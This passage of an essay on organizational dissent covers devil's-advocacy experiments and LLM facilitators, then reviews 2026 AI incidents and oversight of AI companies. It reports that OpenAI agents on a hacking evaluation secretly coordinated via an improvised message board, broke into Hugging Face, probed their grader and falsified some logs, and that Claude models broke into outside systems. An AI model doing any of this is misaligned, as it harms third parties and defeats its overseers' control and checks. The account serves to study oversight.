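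Managers' reasons for overruling a dissent are more useful when the flight can test them. "From a risk perspective, we feel very confident", a senior NASA official said of Artemis II in September 2025, as Scientific American reports. That statement gave engineers nothing specific to check. The prediction that a new flight path would reduce char loss was a much better answer, because engineers could inspect the heat shield afterward to see whether it was right. NASA could get more testable predictions by requiring the manager who overrules a dissent to write down what the flight should show if the dissenter is wrong, and to send the dissenter the results.

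## Does assigned disagreement change judgments? Experiments and a calculation

The cases from Israel and NASA can't show whether an assigned critic improves decisions, because nobody can rerun October 1973 or a launch review with and without a critic. Experimenters can come close by giving many groups the same problem, putting a critic in some of them and comparing the results. Most have used students who met once to solve a problem with a known answer, which is very different from an office that argues with the same analysts for years.

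### Groups told to argue

In the 1980s, management researchers tested two ways of making disagreement a formal part of a meeting. In devil's advocacy, someone attacks the group's plan. In dialectical inquiry, the critic must also offer a rival plan based on different assumptions. By these definitions, a devil's-advocate paper from Israel's Control Department is closer to dialectical inquiry, because it argues a complete opposing thesis.

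David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan published the best-known comparison in 1986. Their groups analyzed a business case using either one of these methods or consensus, in which members talk until they agree. Judges rated each group's assumptions and plans. The groups that had to argue did better than the consensus groups, but their members were less satisfied. The study's reliance on ratings is a weakness, since judges may favor a plan that spells out its assumptions whether or not it would work.

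Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, suggested why argument had helped. Groups using either conflict method made significantly better recommendations than their members did alone, on average, but consensus groups did not. Reaching consensus had apparently added little to what the members could do alone.

*Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) partly addressed the complaint about students and single sessions by following fast-rising middle managers who used the methods repeatedly. Both conflict methods again beat consensus, with no difference between them. Managers who used them reported rethinking their own assumptions more but were less willing to accept their group's decision, which matters if they have to carry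 it out. With practice, groups using any of the three methods decided faster and better and reacted more favorably.

A replication with a computerized business game gave a less clear result. In *The Boundaries Extended*, Chanin and Simko (1991) tested sixteen groups of four students and eight groups of four managers. Dialectical inquiry groups spent more on factories and research than devil's advocacy, consensus or control groups. Chanin and Simko treated higher spending as better long-term planning, which is a debatable measure of a good decision. Only two groups of managers tried each method.

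Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis pooled the experiments on both techniques. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues cite it as evidence that such techniques improve group decisions. They add that the benefit may come from the structure these techniques give a discussion rather than from the disagreement. The usual comparison is also with a fairly weak alternative. According to Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, past research showed both techniques improving on "nonconflictual, expert-based approaches", where nobody argues against the expert.

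These studies are good evidence that an assigned argument can work better than no argument. But the critic was part of the group that made the decision, so the others had to deal with the criticism before they could finish. By contrast, the Control Department usually sends a paper to people who can ignore it.

### Does the dissenter have to mean it?

Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist at Berkeley, had long doubted that role-playing could replace real disagreement. In *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018), she describes two experiments that kept the arguments identical and varied only their apparent source.

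In the first experiment, begun in 1998, four people sat at a table behind partitions and discussed by computer how much to pay a personal injury victim. All of them started with a low figure. Each participant saw messages that appeared to come from the other three, but the experimenters had written them in advance. In some groups everyone agreed, while in others one person argued for a high payment, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

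Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter produced more thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts defending their original position, apparently because the assigned critic helped them rehearse their own arguments.

The second experiment, published in 2001, tested whether a devil's advocate would do better if they believed the argument. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds with an accomplice of the experimenters, who typed the same script every time. The devil's advocate's real opinion was unknown to the group in one version, opposed to the script in another, and known to match it in a third. Participants then proposed as many solutions as they could. They produced more solutions, and more creative ones, only when the accomplice dissented sincerely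 without being assigned the role of devil's advocate. The advocate known to agree with the script did no better than the other two advocates.

That last result is odd if people listen to dissent only for information, because a person's belief is the same evidence whether or not somebody asked them to speak. Nemeth suggests that listeners treat anyone in the role of devil's advocate as an actor, and that there is little point in trying to change an actor's mind. American intelligence managers complained in 1974 that policymakers couldn't use an objection nobody vouched for, but her result suggests that vouching for it may not be enough. If so, the head of the Control Department can't solve the problem just by believing what he writes.

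Nemeth's and Schweiger's findings may not conflict, because they measured different things. Schweiger's results were scores for plans, while Nemeth counted thoughts and solutions, and Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that more creative solutions aren't necessarily better ones. Nemeth's accomplice also had to stick to a script, whereas a real devil's advocate can answer a bad rebuttal, and much of the value may come from doing so.

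Outside the laboratory, assigned critics may also make weaker arguments. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) notes in its review of the research that people often struggle to argue for something they don't believe. Language models may have a similar weakness. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) measured models' prior positions on subjective questions, had them debate, and found them more persuasive when they argued for the side they already favored. Nemeth's experiments used identical scripts, which removed this difference, so her results may understate the handicap of an assigned critic who has to write the case as well as deliver it.

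### When each person holds part of the answer

Sometimes a group has all the facts it needs, but no member has enough of them to see the answer. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Groups usually handle it badly because they talk mostly about what everyone already knows.

To test whether disagreement helps groups make decisions, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues asked 447 students, in groups of three, to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. Candidate C had seven good points and three bad ones, while the others each had four good and six bad. But each student saw only six points about each candidate. All three members of a group saw every strength of the other candidates, while most of C's strengths were each shown to only one member. In a pretest, only 9 of 83 students who saw such a partial set preferred C.

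The students studied their sheets, named a favorite and gave the sheets back. The experimenters then formed groups according to these real preferences. They had usable recordings of 135 groups.

| Group | Groups choosing C | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone had all the information | 19 of 19 | 100% |
| Partial information, all preferring the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 | 7% |
| Partial information, disagreeing, nobody preferring C | 12 of 46 | 26% |
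| Partial information, disagreeing, one person preferring C | 26 of 42 | 62% |

A dissenter who was right helped most, but groups also did better when every member was wrong in a different way. Groups with disagreement talked for about 26 minutes on average and brought up 71% of the available information, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups that began in agreement. As the disagreeing groups argued about the wrong candidates, they also brought up more facts about C. In one of the unanimous groups, the members compared favorites, found that they agreed and stopped without exchanging any information.

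The evidence that mistaken dissent helps is a modest difference, 12 groups in 46 against 2 in 28, which only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. The experimenters also couldn't assign people entirely at random, because they needed groups with particular preferences. In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus had looked for the same effect and didn't find it. In their experiment, 12% of the divided groups got the answer, against 24% of the others. But it was a poor test, because at most 15 of their 57 groups had the intended pattern of preferences, according to a later analysis.

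Nobody in the 2006 experiment was assigned to disagree, so it supports protecting people who already disagree more directly than it supports hiring someone to disagree. It also applies much better to Israel's failure than to the loss of Columbia. Israel in September 2023 looked a lot like a hidden profile, because the Control Department had the argument about motive and officers in the south had the invasion plan. With Columbia, discussion could not have produced the missing fact, because NASA had never fired foam at a wing panel.

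The students also had an advantage over any intelligence staff, because the experimenters told them that one candidate was clearly best and that each of them knew something the others didn't. Analysts who believe they have already shared all the evidence have less reason to keep talking.

### Language models as devil's advocates

A language model has no career to risk by disagreeing in every meeting, and several teams have now tested models as dissenters. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favorable result. In its experiment, 138 groups of three strangers did a hidden-profile task in which they chose the best of three candidates for a faculty job. In two-thirds of the groups, GPT-5 read the chat and intervened when it judged that this would help. It could summarize the discussion, prompt a quiet member or argue for an alternative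 when agreement came too quickly. It had no information about how the candidates rated.

Fifteen of 46 groups (33%) chose correctly without the model, compared with 26 of 46 (57%) with it. The result with the model was the same whether it wrote to the whole group or to each member privately.

Most participants received both summaries and counterarguments, so it is hard to tell how much of this improvement came from the devil's advocacy. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the right candidate, and groups with the model were far more likely to vote unanimously. Some of the gain may therefore have come from helping people agree, which is the opposite of a devil's advocate's purpose. The members also began with information pointing to different candidates, so they did not share a false belief like the conception.

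A larger experiment found no such improvement. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) assigned 1,475 people in 281 groups to choose a city for a sporting event. Each group had a human facilitator, a GPT-4o facilitator, a single written reminder to share information, or no help. The GPT-4o facilitator got people to share more, but neither it nor the human facilitator significantly changed the final decision. The newer study used a stronger model and a different task, and either could explain why the results differ.

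In both experiments the members were equals. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, tested a hierarchy closer to an office's. Each of their 24 groups had three "seniors" and one "junior", and the instructions led the seniors and the junior to prefer different options. In one version the model posted its own counterarguments. The juniors liked this and felt less alone, but the seniors still mostly got their way.

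In another version, a junior could send an objection privately to the model, which rephrased it and posted it as its own. This was meant to protect juniors, but their average rating of how safe they felt fell to 3.17, from 4.25 with no model. They watched the seniors pass over their ideas, and one senior explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it."

Nemeth had found that a sincere opinion loses its force when it comes from someone assigned to disagree. Here the junior's sincere opinion also lost its force, because it seemed to come from a machine built to disagree. If the Control Department ever forwards a warning from a sergeant like V., this is a reason to name her if she is willing.

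Making people less sure of a consensus doesn't necessarily make them more accurate, either. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people made predictions, such as whether an offender would commit another crime, with advice from three AI systems. When the systems disagreed, people relied less on the majority's answer, but their decisions did not reliably improve.

Nearly all of these tasks have an answer that the experimenter can check. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents* criticizes earlier work on AI devil's advocates for the same reason. No one could look up what Hamas intended in September 2023, and no one can look up whether an odd episode with an AI system was a fluke.

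### How much should an objection move a reader?

Someone who has just received an objection needs to know how much more likely the danger is now. Bayes' rule gives the answer in terms of odds:

$$\text{odds after the objection}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{P(\text{office objects}\mid\text{danger is real})}{P(\text{office objects}\mid\text{no danger})}$$

The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which depends on how often the office objects when it should and how often it objects when it shouldn't.

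Suppose that 2% of reassuring assessments miss a real danger, so the odds of danger are 1 to 49. A selective office objects in 60% of the cases where the danger is real and 10% of those where it isn't. An objection therefore has a likelihood ratio of 6 and raises the odds to 6 to 49, a probability of 6/55, or about 11%.

Now compare a quarrelsome office, which also objects in 60% of the real cases but in 50% of the others. Its likelihood ratio is only 1.2, and an objection raises the probability to about 2.4%. If an office always objects, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 2%. Over 1,000 assessments, 20 of them dangerously wrong, the three offices would do this:

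| Office | Correct objections | Needless objections | Chance of danger after an objection | Chance of danger after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 12 | 98 | 10.9% | 0.9% |
| Quarrelsome | 12 | 490 | 2.4% | 1.6% |
| Always objects | 20 | 980 | 2.0% | It is never silent |

An inquiry that looked only at disasters would rank these offices in the wrong order, because it would miss the differences in how many needless objections they raised. The office that always objects would come first, having objected before all 20 disasters, and the other two would tie with 12 each.

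The Control Department's formal devil's-advocate papers are rare, but that makes them more informative only if its staff choose the subjects because they see something wrong. An office that objected to a random tenth of all assessments would object in 10% of the real cases and 10% of the others. Its likelihood ratio would be 1, the same as if it always objected.

These rates are invented. An organization could estimate real ones from a complete record of when its critic did and didn't object, though it might need decades of records to include enough real dangers.

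### When a precaution pays

Even an 11% chance of danger means that the objection is probably mistaken. Whether to act on it depends on what acting costs. If a precaution costs $C$ and would avert a loss of $L$, it pays on average when

$$p\times L>C,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{C}{L}.$$

A precaution that costs one-twentieth of the loss it averts is worth taking only if the probability of that loss is above 5%. At the initial 2%, it isn't worth taking. An objection from the selective office raises the probability to 11%, which makes the precaution worthwhile. An objection from either of the other offices leaves the probability below 5%, so a sensible reader would consider the objection but still not take the precaution.

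Suppose each precaution counts as a loss of 1 unit and each unprevented disaster as a loss of 20. Over the 1,000 assessments, someone who ignored all objections would lose 400 units. Someone who acted on every objection from the selective office would take 110 precautions and suffer 8 disasters, for a total loss of 270. Someone who did the same with the quarrelsome office would lose 662, considerably more than with no office.

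The threshold for taking the precaution matters as much as the type of office. If the precaution cost only a hundredth of the loss, it would be worth taking at a 2% probability, before anyone objected. The missile defenses on the Hanit were probably such a case. The selective office would then be useful when it did not object, because that would lower the probability to 0.9% and make it reasonable to skip the precaution. If the precaution cost a fifth of the loss, an objection from any of the offices would not be enough to justify it.

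An office's verdict can therefore change a decision only when the threshold lies between the probability after silence and the probability after an objection. That range is 0.9% to 10.9% for the selective office, which covers many practical choices, and 1.6% to 2.4% for the quarrelsome office. The office that always objects has no such range.

### What the calculation leaves out

A strong reply in defense of devil's advocacy is that the calculation counts only whether the office objected and ignores what it wrote. A memo pointing out that nobody had tested foam against a wing panel would have been true and worth acting on, even if its author objected to everything.

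The objection might also lead someone to get new evidence. Suppose the office that always objects persuades managers to run a test that gives a warning in 80% of the real cases and 5% of the others. The objection itself is still not evidence, but a warning from the test has a likelihood ratio of 16, so it raises the probability from 2% to about 25%, well over the 5% threshold. The experiment with the airline pilots gives this reply some support, since dissenters who favored the wrong candidate still got their groups to bring out more facts.

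Being selective still helps, because tests take money and attention. The office that always objects would ask for 1,000 tests, and the selective office would ask for 110. When the selective office's objection and the test both point to danger, the probability of danger rises to about 66%, if the office and the test don't make the same mistakes.

The calculation also treats the initial 2% rate of dangerous errors as fixed. Analysts who expect a challenge may correct some of their errors before they publish, as the former heads of the Control Department claim. If this removed a quarter of the dangerous errors, the rate would fall to 1.5%, and no objection would appear in the record. None of these experiments measured that effect, though it may be the best argument for making such an office permanent.

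How far the reply applies depends on whether the reader can check what the critic has written. Anyone at NASA could have looked for a record of a foam test, found none, and asked for one without knowing how often the memo's writer had been right before. The Control Department's warnings of September 2023 were vaguer, so a reader who didn't ask for more detail had little except the department's reputation to judge them by.

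## Who interprets AI incidents now, and who can disagree

Outsiders who doubt an AI company's account of an incident usually can't test it, because the company owns the model and the records of what it did. Someone at NASA who doubted that a wing could survive a foam strike could at least ask for a test. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is unusually well documented because OpenAI, whose AI agents carried it out, let outside researchers read many of its records of the agents' actions. The researchers and OpenAI disagreed somewhat about why the agents broke in.

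### The break-in

Early that month OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, AI models that carry out long tasks on their own, on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to attack a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access. Most of those later involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not plan to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company sells.

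Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. The agents had found a way to leave messages in a shared internal service, and they used the messages to look for ways to cheat.

The evaluation nonprofit METR reconstructed what followed with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Between July 11 and 13, the agents got into parts of its production systems and took private code and data.

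Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the break-in first and announced it on July 16. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that it had hired outside forensic specialists and informed law enforcement. After a separate alert, OpenAI found evidence on July 20 linking the attack to its own agents, and said so publicly the next day. Hugging Face could see from its logs what the intruders had done, but only OpenAI had records of the agents' reasoning.

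### Were the agents after the answers or the grader?

OpenAI describes the agents' behavior as reward hacking, or scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend. It says the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online" and broke into Hugging Face to steal them.

METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the grader worked, and hoped that Hugging Face had that information. Many could already produce the secret string for any task, but they hesitated to use it because they believed the grader would read their records and fail any agent that had obtained the string improperly. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so these agents could have passed with the method they already had.

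The best evidence for METR's reading comes from 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. METR had an AI model classify their reasoning, and it found that about 60 were mainly interested in the grader and about 30 in solutions or records of other agents' attempts. But 97 showed some interest in the grader and 89 in solutions or records, so most were interested in both. METR says the two motives were often ambiguous and that it had no time to check the classifications carefully. The evidence moderately favors METR's reading.

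What OpenAI should fix depends on which explanation is right. If the agents were stealing answers, OpenAI can remove impossible tasks and guard the solutions better. If they were studying the automated grader to fool it, the same habit could undermine other automated checks, including those meant to catch dangerous behavior. Both investigations found little sign that the agents were trying to deceive human reviewers, which is somewhat reassuring.

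Neither motive explains why so many agents helped one another to their own disadvantage. Some deliberately risked failing their own task to get information for the rest. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain settings, so the agents may have treated messages from other agents as instructions. OpenAI likewise thinks the unauthorized messaging grew out of training with an official collaboration tool.

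Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task, and a few had ethical objections. Those that objected mostly did so to other agents. One refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data, and the agent that had proposed it backed down. But a search of roughly 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered telling a human, and none that did.

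### An outlier or a trend?

OpenAI calls the episode "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario" and attributes it to a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. It also notes that the agents ran without the safeguards it gives customers. In its later experiments, adding the instructions and software that surround its commercial products cut the tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

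OpenAI's report also contains good evidence of a trend. Agents had been leaving each other messages in the same service since May. During one of the training runs that produced the main model, agents increasingly probed systems outside their task. The overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed fairly flat, but the more serious kind rose sharply. Training had sometimes rewarded such behavior, because an agent that broke the rules could still complete the task. METR notes that other developers' agents have also set up improvised message boards.

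Both descriptions can be true, since an attack on this scale may need unusual circumstances while the tendency behind it is common. The tendency matters more to anyone deciding whether to run the next experiment, because new circumstances may bring it out in another form.

METR had earlier listed four questions for investigators to ask: whether an incident belongs to a wider pattern, whether the agents would do worse things in other conditions, how training produced the behavior, and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. A full inquiry could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. METR's agreement with OpenAI left out all four questions, and METR's team spent six days on site.

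### Evidence on loan

OpenAI set the dates as well as the scope. METR could examine only the period from June 26 to July 13, which excluded the first messages in May and an episode on July 19, when agents broke into more of OpenAI's own systems. METR also couldn't question the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI twice invited the team back and eventually supplied almost every transcript from agents that had used the main message board. METR substantially revised its report as a result. OpenAI deserves credit for providing the additional transcripts, but the revision also shows how much an outside reviewer's conclusions can depend on which files the company chooses to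 share.

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so METR delegated most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found that these agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about, and it could not rule out that they had misled it. METR's review was still better than Aman's review of its own Hamas assessment in September 2023, because people checked some of the agents' output and published their doubts about the rest.

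The two reports also appear to conflict on a point of fact. METR estimates that agents had falsified some entries in about 7% of its transcripts, all in small and obvious experiments. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. The two organizations may be referring to different copies of the records. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and its agreement did not cover checking that report.

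OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR's private version had more than 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed METR to publish 30 of them, and METR paraphrased others. METR says the public version omits nothing important to its conclusions, except where marked.

METR discloses in a footnote that it knew its report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced its choices while drafting the report and negotiating redactions. METR stands by its findings, but it depends on the companies' goodwill much as the head of Israel's Control Department depends on the director of Aman.

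### The warnings before July 8

OpenAI staff had seen several signs of trouble before the agents started the message board they used in the attack. Around May 26, an internal team noticed an agent using an earlier board and accessing the internet without permission. OpenAI does not say what the team did about it. On June 27, a security tool flagged unusual activity, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the internal service to exchange messages. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

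On July 4 the agents' activity crashed the service. Responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline and closed the security holes they knew about. When OpenAI restarted its hacking evaluations on July 7, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

This resembles the shuttle's foam strikes more than Lieutenant Siman-Tov's papers, because OpenAI's account mentions nobody who argued for stopping the run and was overruled. The first three of the five questions have discouraging answers: OpenAI had the June warning on record, but its meaning did not reach the leaders, and the published account gives no reason for letting the run continue. The responders sensibly treated the July episode as a security fault and fixed it, but they also needed to ask why the agents kept doing this.

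The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted an independent body at NASA to decide what counts as an anomaly. At OpenAI, that decision fell to whoever was on call. The company now says such anomalies don't fit neatly into its categories of safety and security incidents. It is writing rules on what staff must escalate and who may pause or restart an activity.

Under a new rule, OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes of a severe alert that it is a false alarm. This is an improvement because it puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, as the Board had wanted at NASA. But its value depends on how carefully responders investigate in that time, and a team that gets many false alarms may learn to dismiss them quickly.

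### Who else can object

Several other bodies can challenge a company's reading of an incident. They differ greatly in what they can do about it.

| Who | What they can see | What they can publish | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident responders at OpenAI | Alerts and internal records | Nothing without the company's consent | The experiment that caused a severe alert |
| OpenAI's board-level safety committee | The company's safety and security practices | Nothing on a fixed schedule | The release of a model |
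| METR and similar evaluators | What the company agrees to share | Whatever remains after redaction | Nothing |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments | Anonymized annual summaries, from 2027 | Nothing, though the attorney general can seek fines |
| The European Commission's AI Office | Incident reports, and documents and models it demands | Findings, within confidentiality rules | The sale of a model in the EU |
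| Government testing institutes in the US and Britain | Models that companies provide, and their own test results | Selected results | Nothing on their own authority |

Most of these powers concern selling or releasing a model. The model that did most of the damage in July was never going on sale, so a committee's power to block a release would not have applied. The staff best placed to stop the test decided to let it run.

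### Reviewers on the payroll

OpenAI has two layers of internal review. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's safety leaders, assesses safeguards and makes recommendations to management. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board provides what the company calls independent oversight. OpenAI says both have reviewed its response to the incident, but does not report whether either disagreed with any part of it.

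Anthropic has a team called Alignment Stress-Testing that criticizes the company's safety arguments. Outside reviewers can sometimes see the team's work, which makes it harder for management to ignore. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4.6. For that review, Anthropic gave METR a draft of the team's critique, five passages missing from the public version, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

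Anthropic gave a Claude model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft of the company's August risk report misrepresented, left out or needlessly redacted anything the company knew. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the review took 24 minutes and that Claude began by disclosing its conflict of interest. The table of contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists Claude's review as a separate section.

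As a reviewer, Claude has wider access than most human critics and no career to protect. But the company that wrote the report also trained Claude, and a risk report is partly about whether models like Claude are trustworthy. A specific omission that Claude finds is much more useful than a clean verdict would be, because a person can check the omission.

Employees outside these groups can raise concerns under their companies' policies. OpenAI published its policy in 2024 and has an anonymous hotline. Anthropic's safety policy has included an anonymous way to report suspected breaches of that policy. These channels suit someone who has seen a broken rule. An engineer who saw the same agents' messages as everyone else in June, but thought they meant something worse than a security fault, would have had no breach to report.

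### What the law requires and protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. As enacted, it requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The public can also report incidents.

The definition leaves a lot open to interpretation. Most of the categories require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, none of which is known to have occurred in July. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. It excludes behavior in an evaluation designed to bring out that deception, and it applies only if the episode shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. ExploitGym measures hacking rather than deception, so the exclusion may not apply. It is also unclear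 whether the agents' attempts to fool a grader show a higher risk of catastrophe, and OpenAI and METR disagree on a closely related question. The company interprets the definition first, because it has to decide whether to file a report.

The Act also protects employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. Their employer may not retaliate against them for warning the authorities, or a superior, of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or of a violation of the Act. A researcher who comes across alarming transcripts while doing other work may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mostly protects people who report lawbreaking.

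The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send monthly updates on the investigation and any action taken to anyone who files a report, and inform officers and directors of the reports every quarter. This is more than Aman's rules guarantee, but a developer can still write in a monthly update that the matter is under review without addressing the person's argument.

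The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that fail to do so, and EU law has protected whistleblowers who report breaches of the Act, including contractors and former employees as well as staff. Authorities normally have to give whistleblowers feedback within three months.

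But the Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption could therefore cover the internal research model, which led the attack and is not on the market, but not GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a minor part and is. If the Act does not apply, a whistleblower has no breach of it to report.

Both legal systems protect people who report a danger or a violation better than people who dispute an interpretation. They would have given little protection to V. in Unit 8200, because her superiors accepted her facts but rejected her interpretation of them.

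Unlike other outsiders, the testing institutes can generate their own evidence. Britain's AI Security Institute has published an incident report about unauthorized behavior by agents during hacking tests, which METR cites as a sign that improvised message boards are not unique to OpenAI. An institute that sees the same behavior in its own tests doesn't have to ask a company for the transcripts, but it still can't examine a model that the company doesn't share.

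### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic more than once. In a May review, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about models that automate AI research. METR then updated its review, expecting Anthropic to revise the public report, and published both versions with an account of the differences, so readers can see what METR first objected to and what changed. No comparable record is public for the Control Department's September 2023 notes.

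The next dispute was about how much AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research. The company's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for this. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares that statement with the private version, as METR described it, in which the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

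METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low. But METR thought Anthropic's report had understated the acceleration, and found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and said that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

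The gap between 1.97 and 2 is not statistically meaningful. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate of the speedup was about two, and that METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3. That estimate covers all causes, and METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, so it isn't quite the quantity in Anthropic's sentence. Anthropic admitted in its private wording that the answer might be yes, but its public wording sounded like a clear no. Readers outside the company needed to know about this doubt, and they learned of it only because a reviewer had read both versions.

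METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working on its assessment at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks, and they held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment and could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

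That is a serious reason, because competitors will carefully read any document that explains how AI doubled one company's pace, and a faster race could make everyone less safe. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and outsiders can't tell how much each consideration counted. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second outside opinion would help most in those cases, but the redactions prevent anyone else from giving one.

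METR's previous review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), drew only on the company's internal report. Anthropic had more power over that review than over the November assessment, including a veto on publication, but used that power less and did not remove a word. In the November assessment, METR saw far more but could publish a much smaller share of what it saw. This may simply be because better access exposes a reviewer to more secrets, but readers still have to take the best-informed criticism largely on trust.

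On November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The policy allows either basis. Anthropic therefore reached the conclusion METR had called plausible without conceding that its own August report was wrong. The timing suggests that METR's criticism may have played a part, but Anthropic also gained new information about its own progress during the same weeks.

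### Leaving

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter that month also included a response from Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science. Hubinger's personal estimate put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he considered current models low-risk. He therefore accepted much of Coxon's warning, but his estimate does not settle whether Anthropic is acting responsibly given such a risk.

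David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. But Robinson's complaint was about culture, and stronger controls may do little for a culture in which people don't raise problems or don't get an answer when they do.

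When people resign over a warning, few listeners will suspect them of playing a role, as they might suspect an assigned devil's advocate. But people who resign also lose access to the evidence. They can't examine the next incident, and confidentiality may stop them from describing the last one, so the public has little to check their conclusion against.

It is not established whether either of them tried the internal routes first. Robinson's case is more puzzling, because the person who drafts a company's safety reports can argue over every sentence about risk. Robinson may have made those arguments and lost, objected to something no report covered, or learned from experience that arguing was pointless. Each possibility would call for a different remedy, and the resignations alone are not enough to tell which applies.

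From 2027, California's attorney general must publish anonymized information each year about the warnings that employees send to the state under the new law. This information will not cover employees who were overruled in a meeting and resigned without warning the state.

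## What a dissent body for AI incidents would need

An employee who thinks their company has misread an incident needs someone to tell and a way to find out who is right. A company's first explanation can be wrong. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic revised its explanation of one set of incidents twice in six weeks.

### An explanation revised twice

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during hacking tests. The test instructions said that Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow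 task.

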